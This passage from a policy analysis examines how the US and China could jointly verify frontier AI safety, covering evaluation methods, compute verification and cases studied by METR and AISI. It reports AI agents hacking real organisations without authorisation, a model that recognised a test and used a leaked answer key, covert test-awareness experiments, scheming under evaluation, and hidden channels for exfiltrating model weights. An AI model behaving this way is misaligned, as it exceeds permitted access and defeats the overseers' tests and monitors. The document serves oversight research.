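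OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet, and neither had noticed the mistake. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

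Anthropic's staff began looking on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the company's files for up to three months, but staff had no reason to search for it until one came from a competitor. A joint lab that absorbed both companies would lose that kind of prompt, a drawback of merging that Goldstein and Salib do not consider.

The two companies appear to have made mistakes rather than hidden results they understood. A warning did not reach the right manager, monitors did not cover every test, and two organisations each misread the setup. Rivalry between partners would not prevent such mistakes, and might make them worse if American and Chinese teams were slow to share bad news. A rule like Hastings-Woodhouse's, which sends warnings to the board, the auditors and the risk team, would have helped more.

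Outsiders have also examined these companies. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the Hugging Face incident. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day that OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the terms. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

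OpenAI also set the scope, which covered events from 26 June onward and excluded its own investigation process. The investigators therefore did not examine why the warning in late May went no further, the question that matters most for self-monitoring. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise.

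METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It depended more on being invited. METR admits that it feared discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Power companies that pay for their own regulation have less influence over their inspectors than OpenAI had over METR, because they cannot keep the inspectors out.

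Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The main finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that the models were still too clumsy to do meaningful damage that way.

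For that exercise one researcher, David Rein, worked inside Anthropic and looked for weaknesses that a model might exploit. This is the closest existing parallel to a partner's resident staff, and it produced specific findings that an outsider reading published reports could hardly have made. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a British safety evaluation, conducted from outside, also found problems, with agents based on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. These examples weaken the 1946 claim that only builders can stay competent enough to inspect. But METR's investigators had a lot of help from the companies' staff, and no Chinese company took part in its four-company exercise.

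### How governments could find out

Governments could compare the four arrangements before building a joint lab. They could hide known faults in a set of test models and their records, then ask an in-house team, a joint inspectorate, an outside agency and resident staff to find them. If a team caught 29 faults in a row, governments could be about 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of faults of that kind. That is the rate needed to deter cheating when the gain from it is nine times the loss from being caught. Catching five in a row would give similar confidence that the team would catch at least half.

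To study collusion, the organisers could promise some teams from both countries a large bonus if the model were released on time, then check whether those teams reported fewer faults than the others. Fewer reports would be a serious warning, but a similar number would prove little, because a bonus is much weaker than pressure from two governments.

Real incidents would provide better evidence if companies recorded them consistently. METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour and have the causes of the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If each log included the dates of the first sign of trouble, the first warning to managers and the first notice to outsiders, governments could see which arrangements shortened the delays between them. At OpenAI,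 about eight weeks passed between the first internal observation and the alert that exposed the July incident.

No experiment of this kind could show how two governments would behave when an unfavorable report threatened something they both badly wanted. The United States and China could find out on a small scale by setting up a testing institute, giving it one American and one Chinese model, and promising in advance to publish its findings. The trial would become useful when the institute found something that embarrassed both governments.

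## Can safety be measured in a way that rivals would both accept?

A testing institute that published everything could still fail to persuade Washington and Beijing, because AI tests rarely give results as firm as a weight or a length. Evaluators mostly measure three things. They test for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks such as breaking into a computer network or explaining how to grow a pathogen. They test behaviour under pressure by recording what the model does in situations set up so that cheating or deceiving someone would help it. They test the strength of its safeguards by counting how often people or other AI models can trick it into giving forbidden help.

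### From test scores to a verdict

A safety case joins these results into one argument. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not sabotage the lab's research. The developer can argue that the model lacks the skill, that it would not try, or that monitoring would stop it. Roughly,

chance of harm = chance the model is able × chance it tries, if able × chance it gets past the safeguards, if it tries

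For a weak model, the first factor is close to zero and the others hardly matter. For a very capable model, it is close to one, so the argument depends on the model's behaviour and the safeguards, which are harder to measure. If an able model attempted sabotage in 5% of the situations that allowed it, and monitoring missed one attempt in 100, the model would succeed in one such situation in 2,000. The true figure would be higher if the model attempted sabotage when monitoring was weak.

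*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument of this kind about the models Anthropic had in use that summer. It finds a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. This format would suit a joint lab, because a Chinese reviewer could challenge a particular step instead of only rejecting the conclusion. But officials can't compare "very low" with a numerical limit, and an American and a Chinese official might take it to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

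### Why a clean test proves little

A test can prove that a danger exists. If a model writes a program that breaks into a system, both sides can run the program and confirm that it works. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. In May 2025 Anthropic had not shown that its model Claude Opus 4 could seriously help a novice trying to make a weapon of mass destruction, but it put stronger safeguards on the model because it could no longer rule this out.

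Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out statistically. If a model misbehaves at random with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. A model that misbehaved at that rate and carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

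Even that many trials would help only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) names the difference between the two and gives an example. A model schemes against its operators in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. But other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, which would put the real rate at 25%, far over the limit. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

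Some claims hold despite this problem. If a model does something in a test, it is capable of doing it, however it behaves elsewhere. An upper limit on how often it misbehaves is also sound if the test makes misbehaviour more likely than ordinary use does, for instance by giving the model unusually strong incentives to misbehave. A joint lab's inspectors would do well to limit their reports to such claims, but governments waiting for a release will want them to say that the model is safe.

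### Models that recognise tests

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of the questions that it was taking a test of web research. The model then identified the test, found the answer key online and used it.

Companies usually look for this kind of recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that show why this is unreliable. When AISI asked models afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning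 would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Researchers can also check the numbers a model computes internally for signs that it recognizes a test. To find out how well this works, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, to reveal when it believed it was taking a test by putting the symbol § in its final answer, without mentioning that belief in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods that had no information about the symbol, and none reliably predicted when it would appear. The experiment was in some ways easy for the detectors, since the model responded to obvious cues. It marked nearly every question in a well-known multiple-choice exam, but almost none of the tasks in which it acted as an agent.

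The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour is less certain. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. Other researchers found at most small effects in open-weight models. *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control simulated robots, gives mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but the difference may have another cause. Recognition also did not always make the model careful. In one episode, it reasoned that the right response to a simulated test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, then poured it anyway.

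Rivals also have to worry that a partner could deliberately train a model to behave well whenever it detects the inspectors' tests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of real use, which the partners would consider much more sensitive than test scores.

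### What friendly institutes found when they compared results

The closest thing to joint measurement is the work of a network, founded in November 2024, of government institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China is not a member.

In a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores they obtained on primary-school mathematics and on a reading test that included questions with no answer.

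| Institute | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than six points, although everyone agreed on the right answers. After reading one another's code and the model's responses, the testers traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore then corrected its score. If a Chinese institute had reported the lower figure for an American model, many people in Washington would have suspected bias. Rivals could clear up such a misunderstanding the same way, but they might not want to show each other the questions in a test of weapons knowledge.

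The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team had spent longer on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. None of the three scores was wrong, because each measured something slightly different. A joint lab would therefore have to agree on both the test and how hard testers should try. For dangerous abilities, the sensible rule is to accept the highest score that anyone can reproduce, since an attacker would use the best available method.

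A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was larger and harder. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, to test whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two other AI models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. The two AI graders disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, respectively, and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking part, faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the agents may have been more capable than they looked.

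The definition of failure also mattered. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted an agent as failing if it carried out a harmful request even partly, or if it refused a harmless one. For some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools. This definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy the product, but two governments deciding whether it was dangerous would want to separate the harmful agents from the incompetent ones.

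By July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had agreed on its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide mainly covers automated tests of ability. It leaves out four things that a safety case for a frontier system needs: attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents, estimates of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Ten friendly governments needed 20 months to agree on the easier part, so two hostile ones are unlikely to settle the rest at a single summit.

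### Two competitors grade each other

OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer parallel to rival states. In summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, after both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes OpenAI's half, which compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models.

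An automated grader built by OpenAI favoured the company's own models, though nobody had rigged it. Anthropic's models scored somewhat worse than OpenAI's best at resisting one set of tricks, but OpenAI's staff read the responses and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. It often marked a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success, and Claude was more likely to redirect. An American test used on a Chinese model could have the same fault, which would be harder to find if the people checking the responses did not read Chinese well.

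On questions of fact, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on those numbers and still disagree about which model was safer. A hospital might prefer the model that refuses more, while a student might accept more mistakes to get more answers.

Each company was willing to praise its competitor. OpenAI found that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as its own models or better, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This is encouraging, although neither company had much to lose, because the models were already on sale and no verdict could have stopped a release.

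Chinese participation in such work has been slight. In late 2024 Singapore organised a contest in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for cultural bias in four models, two of them American. Outside reviewers have also graded Chinese and Western developers on the same scale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the European company Mistral. A common scale is therefore possible, but the index grades companies' safety practices, and neither government has agreed to be bound by the reviewers' judgments.

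### American and Chinese danger thresholds

Developers and regulators in both countries have written down levels of danger that should trigger action. The table compares the 2025 versions of four sets of these thresholds.

| Framework | What testers measure | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help to a novice |
| Anthropic | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Significant help to someone with basic technical training |
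| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Several dangers, including cyberattacks, pathogens and deception | A yellow line for stronger precautions and a red line for stopping |
| Chinese national standard for public chatbots | Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions | Fewer than 90% acceptable answers, or fewer than 95% refusals of forbidden questions |

The two American companies and the Shanghai laboratory worry about much the same risks. When the laboratory's researchers applied their framework to Chinese and American models in July 2025, they found that none had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. So scientists on both sides can reach compatible judgements, but they use words like "meaningful" and "significant"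 that two governments could interpret very differently.

The chatbot standard has the clearest numbers, but its list of unacceptable answers begins with violations of "core socialist values". In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of DeepSeek's models that counted repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives as a fault. An answer about Taiwan could therefore meet the Chinese standard and count against the model in CAISI's tests. CAISI also tested matters on which the governments might agree. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A joint lab could leave political content to the separate national versions that Goldstein and Salib propose, and set common limits only for the dangers that both countries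 recognise.

Weapons and hacking are also the hardest subjects for rivals to test together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a method for drawing out a model's best performance in a test can also make a rival's model more useful. Tests of cyberattacks may reveal secrets about defences. They judge cooperation on evaluations harder than cooperation on written standards or verification technology, and suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content. Governments could learn to work together that way, but the results would be weak evidence that a frontier system was safe.

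### Who could sign the result

Even if American and Chinese scientists agreed on a measurement, they might not be able to commit their governments to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who understand model testing have little power and the powerful agencies lack that expertise.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but companies cooperate voluntarily and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out Trump's executive order on pre-release reviews. Under the order, national security agencies lead a classified test of models' hacking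 ability, and American officials could hardly share that test with Chinese colleagues. The Energy Department has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

China's Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots the public may use, but it has no specialised body for judging frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association is sometimes treated as CAISI's counterpart, but it is a network of institutes and does not test models. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but they cannot speak for the state. According to the Asia Society analysis, American officials have not engaged seriously with these researchers. The Americans would not be neutral either. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network.

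### Measuring explosions in 1988

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute about measuring nuclear tests by working on it together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on seismic waves recorded far from the test sites.

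The accusation depended on how analysts converted the size of a wave into the size of an explosion. Seismologists later published these formulas for the two main test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons:

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

These formulas give a magnitude of about 6.1 for a legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the Nevada formula by mistake would estimate its yield at more than 400 kilotons. The formulas differ because hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves. American analysts knew this and corrected for it to some extent, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

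American officials preferred to measure at close range. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and worked out the yield by timing how the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Soviet officials preferred distant seismic stations, which were less intrusive. The two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The protocol they signed in 1990 allowed both methods, so the governments did not have to agree on which was better. The treaty came into force that December.

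### The air leak on the space station

Americans and Russians have had much more practice working together on the International Space Station, but they failed to agree on the cause or the danger of an air leak there. The leak was in a small tunnel in Zvezda, a Russian module, and crews had known about it since 2019. By April 2024 the station was losing about 1.7 kg of air a day. Russian engineers blamed tiny vibrations that had gradually cracked the metal. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure and the properties of the metal, and feared that the tunnel might fail catastrophically. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, considered a catastrophic failure unrealistic.

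In November 2024, Bob Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, said that the Russians thought it was safe to continue and NASA thought it was unsafe, but neither could prove its case to the other. NASA's inspector general had reported that September that the agencies had not even agreed on what leak rate would be unacceptable.

In June 2025, after cosmonauts sealed more cracks, the tunnel began to hold its pressure. That could have meant the leak had stopped, or that air from the rest of the station was seeping past the hatch and replacing what escaped. NASA delayed a private mission while engineers investigated. In January 2026, NASA reported that further sealing had stabilised the pressure, though a stable reading does not rule out old cracks growing.

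In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other less than NASA and Roscosmos did, but they had an easier question to answer. They had to measure an explosion's yield, a single quantity that physicists on both sides knew how to calculate, and the treaty had already set the limit. A bomb also can't change its behavior under observation. NASA and Roscosmos had to predict a failure that had never happened, in a module that only one of them owned, without an agreed limit. Measuring a model's abilities is more like measuring yield, provided that the partners fix the test and the method in advance. Estimating the chance that the model will one day act against its operators is closer to predicting whether the tunnel will burst.

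The agencies found a way to work together despite their disagreement. Crews kept the tunnel's hatch closed when the tunnel was not in use. When cosmonauts had to open it, the crew closed the hatch between the Russian and American parts of the station. Partners in a joint lab could likewise agree on precautions before agreeing on causes. For example, if either partner's scientists found a warning sign that the other side could reproduce, the lab would cut the model's access to outside networks until both were satisfied.

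### A blind trial

The two governments could find out fairly cheaply how far their evaluators agree. They could start with one American and one Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so neither government would have to reveal anything secret. Teams from both countries would write down their methods, their pass marks and how they would interpret each possible result, then test the models separately. They would exchange results only when both had finished.

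The organisers could measure national bias by having both teams grade the same responses, with the model's real name removed and an American or Chinese label attached at random. If Chinese graders passed fewer responses labelled American, or American graders passed fewer labelled Chinese, the label would be the only explanation. About 400 responses under each label would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

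They should also correct for chance agreement. In the network's third exercise, the better AI grader agreed with people on about 77% of tasks. Two graders that each fail 60% of responses at random would agree 52% of the time. On that assumption, the better grader achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance, a Cohen's kappa of (77 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.52. Two automated classifiers in *SayDo* reached kappas between 0.85 and 0.92 when judging whether a model suspected a test, so much closer agreement is possible on a well-defined question.

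High agreement would show that the teams shared a standard, but that standard could be wrong. To check, each team should also predict how often the models will misbehave during the next six months of ordinary use. Companies running the models could then let both teams examine a random sample of real sessions, with users' personal details removed. If both teams predicted misbehavior in 5% of sessions but found it in 25%, the test the governments had agreed on would have failed.

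## Can each partner check what the lab's computers are doing?

Even a test that both partners accept is of little use if the lab tests one model and trains another. If the lab's main data centre were in Nevada, for example, American engineers could run an unreported training job on some of its chips, or train the official model on undeclared data. Chinese colleagues in the building might not notice, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

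Researchers have proposed five checks on what the lab's computers are doing. Inspectors would count the chips, account for their running time, obtain a sealed record of every job, repeat a sample of those jobs on a trusted machine, and watch the data entering and leaving the building. Each check covers something the others miss, and a partner that wants to cheat will look for the weakest one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a whole system by its weakest part.

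### Counting chips and hours

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits to data centres in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. They also discuss chips that report their own location. Such a chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the answers from somewhere else. A joint lab could do without location-reporting chips, because staff from both countries can count the chips in person.

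The chip count sets an upper limit on what the site can compute. For 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed, that is about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a month. Inspectors add up how much computation the declared jobs should have taken and compare the total with this limit. Even a 1% gap matters, because it is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as much as MAGIC and MIRI's treaty would each allow for a single training run. The host could also hide a job by exaggerating how long a declared one took.

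Electricity use is harder to fake. A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model and when it runs a finished one, and inspectors can measure the current without seeing any software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector was trained only on the patterns of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

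The detector was built without examples of training, so inspectors did not have to guess how a host might disguise training. Earlier detectors did learn from examples, and Kimpson notes that one caught only 43% of a kind of disguised training that was not among its examples.

These results come from a single chip and a model about 6,000 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Kimpson did not test this approach, or whether a host could defeat the detector by studying it and adjusting the disguise.

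A host could also interfere earlier, while inspectors were recording what permitted work looks like. In Kimpson's data, mixing 18 five-second samples of training into 340 honest samples completely hid one run in which training and ordinary use shared the chip. The detector still raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering. Running a known training job as a test exposes some corrupted recordings, but it would have missed this one because the detector still detected undisguised training.

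Measuring the power supply of a whole site would take far fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for this, but the researchers used simulated data because they had no real measurements from a data centre.

### Sealing the record and replaying a sample

Chip counts and power readings can show that a lab is training something, but inspectors need the lab's own record of its jobs to learn what it is training. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Inspectors therefore also need a way to detect false entries in that record.

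Before anyone chose which entries to check, the lab would give the inspectors a hash of every entry in the record and keep the entries themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint, computed by software, that changes completely if a single character of the original changes. If the lab later rewrote an entry, the new version would not match the hash the inspectors held.

For a training run, each entry would cover one segment and include the weights at the start, the data, the software and the weights at the end. Each segment starts with the weights the previous one produced, so nobody can insert an undeclared segment between two others. The last fingerprint identifies the finished model, which lets inspectors confirm they are testing the model the lab trained.

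In a replay check, inspectors rerun one segment of a training run on a trusted machine. If they end up with the same weights the lab recorded, they have good evidence that the declared data and software produced those weights. They still have to judge whether the data and software were acceptable, because a lab can accurately report training that is dangerous.

Inspectors can replay a random sample of segments instead of all of them. If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors replay *k* of them, the chance of missing every false segment is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *f* at 1% and *k* at 300, that chance is about 5%.

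| Share of segments that is false | Replays needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of replays needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days and the lab divides it into 10,000 segments. Replaying 300 of them takes only 3% of the original compute, though that is still expensive, at 3,000 chips for another 100 days.

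Random sampling is unlikely to catch a host who falsifies only one segment. If inspectors replayed 300 of 10,000 segments, they would have a 3% chance of finding the false one, and they would have to replay 9,500 for a 95% chance. This is a serious gap because a host might need to alter very little of the training data to plant a hidden weakness in the model.

Inspectors can improve their checks by choosing segments more carefully. An earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, prioritized the segments that changed the weights most, but a host who knew the rule could keep the false changes small. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking an outside contractor's fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), has the contractor seal measurements of each training step, then groups the steps by those measurements and samples at random within each group. A host may also be able to forge a record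 that passes a replay without having done the work, and Baker and colleagues say catching such forgeries takes further tests.

### Getting the same answer twice

A replay is easiest to interpret if an honest job gives exactly the same result every time, but on AI chips it often doesn't. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

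AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on which other jobs the chips are handling. A different order can change the total slightly. That can lead a language model to choose a different word, which then affects every later word. During training, such differences build up in the weights.

Inspectors could replay a model's answers and accept small differences from the originals. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether the differences are larger than harmless rounding can explain. A large difference suggests that the operator used another model, changed its settings or stored its weights less precisely to save money. But any tolerance for honest error also lets an operator cheat in ways that change the answers only slightly.

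The alternative is to fix the order of addition, which means using the same type of chip, the same software and the same grouping of jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites software from DeepSeek that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, reportedly loses about 5% in speed when it does this. The joint lab would also have to record the starting values of its random-number generators and how it divided each job among the chips.

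Needing the same type of chip is awkward if one side doesn't trust the manufacturer. Inspectors could imitate the chip in software on their own machines, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small jobs.

Even with repeatable arithmetic, faulty hardware or a cosmic ray will occasionally change a number. If one honest segment in 10,000 contained such an error and inspectors replayed 300 segments a day, they would find an innocent mismatch about once a month. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a cheat could blame a malfunction whenever inspectors found a mismatch, but that an agreement would soon collapse if they treated every such error as cheating. The partners would therefore need to agree in advance how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues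 suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on, if necessary, to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary halt of the cluster.

A successful replay does not rule out jobs that the lab never recorded. The account of chip-hours should expose a large unrecorded job, but a small one could fall within the margin of error. Inspectors would then have to catch its results as they left the lab.

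### Watching the wires

Most hidden jobs are useless until their results leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would fingerprint everything that passed through, while the lab kept the original data. Inspectors could later choose any fingerprint, demand the matching data and replay the declared job to check that it had produced that data.

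A cheat could try to hide a message in the timing of the data packets or in spare fields of their address labels. The gateway would prevent this by releasing packets on a fixed schedule and overwriting the spare fields.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If replays tolerate small differences, a cheat can choose between nearly equivalent words to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of one) could hide 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy and the cheat controls every answer. Even so, the risk makes repeatable arithmetic worth some loss of speed, because requiring each answer to match its replay exactly would close this leak.

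A cheat could also fake hardware failures and send a message by choosing when each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take millions of years to leak, but a typical 256-bit encryption key could leak in about six hours.

The gateway does not limit messages going into the data centre, and it works only if data has no other way out. A hidden radio, signals sent through the power lines or an employee carrying out a drive would all bypass it, so the building would still need guards and searches.

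A cruder method limits the flow of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that large training runs normally need. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours. But developers are learning to train with fewer exchanges, which will make the limit less effective. A joint lab could use this method in data centres that only run finished models, but not where it trains new ones.

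### Six approaches and one shared flaw

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent approaches to verification. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own jobs | Rivals may not trust the maker, and flaws are hard to repair |
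| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors, with replay | Inspectors compare power use and repeated jobs with the record | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
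| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

In their view, each approach could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and using several would mean that if one failed, others could still work. The approaches that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a conspiracy involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. But a state could give the secret part of the work to a small, closely watched team. And as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

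Combining the approaches helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each misses half of all violations, all six miss a given violation only 0.5<sup>6</sup> of the time, or 1.6%. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single flaw defeats all six, the chance of missing a violation rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.016, or about 6.5%, most of it from the shared flaw. Adding a seventh independent check would lower that only to 5.7%, while halving the risk of the shared flaw would lower it to 4.0%.

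Several flaws could affect more than one approach. A hidden circuit in chips from one factory might corrupt the network taps, the sensors and the replay machine together. If the host's security service controlled the building, it could tamper with all the equipment and intimidate the staff. If the two governments colluded, they could disable even approaches that share no technology, and adding another sensor would not help.

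### A device that both sides could trust

Each government would distrust a monitor the other had designed. Security features built into AI chips are unlikely to remove that distrust, because researchers have repeatedly published attacks on secure hardware.

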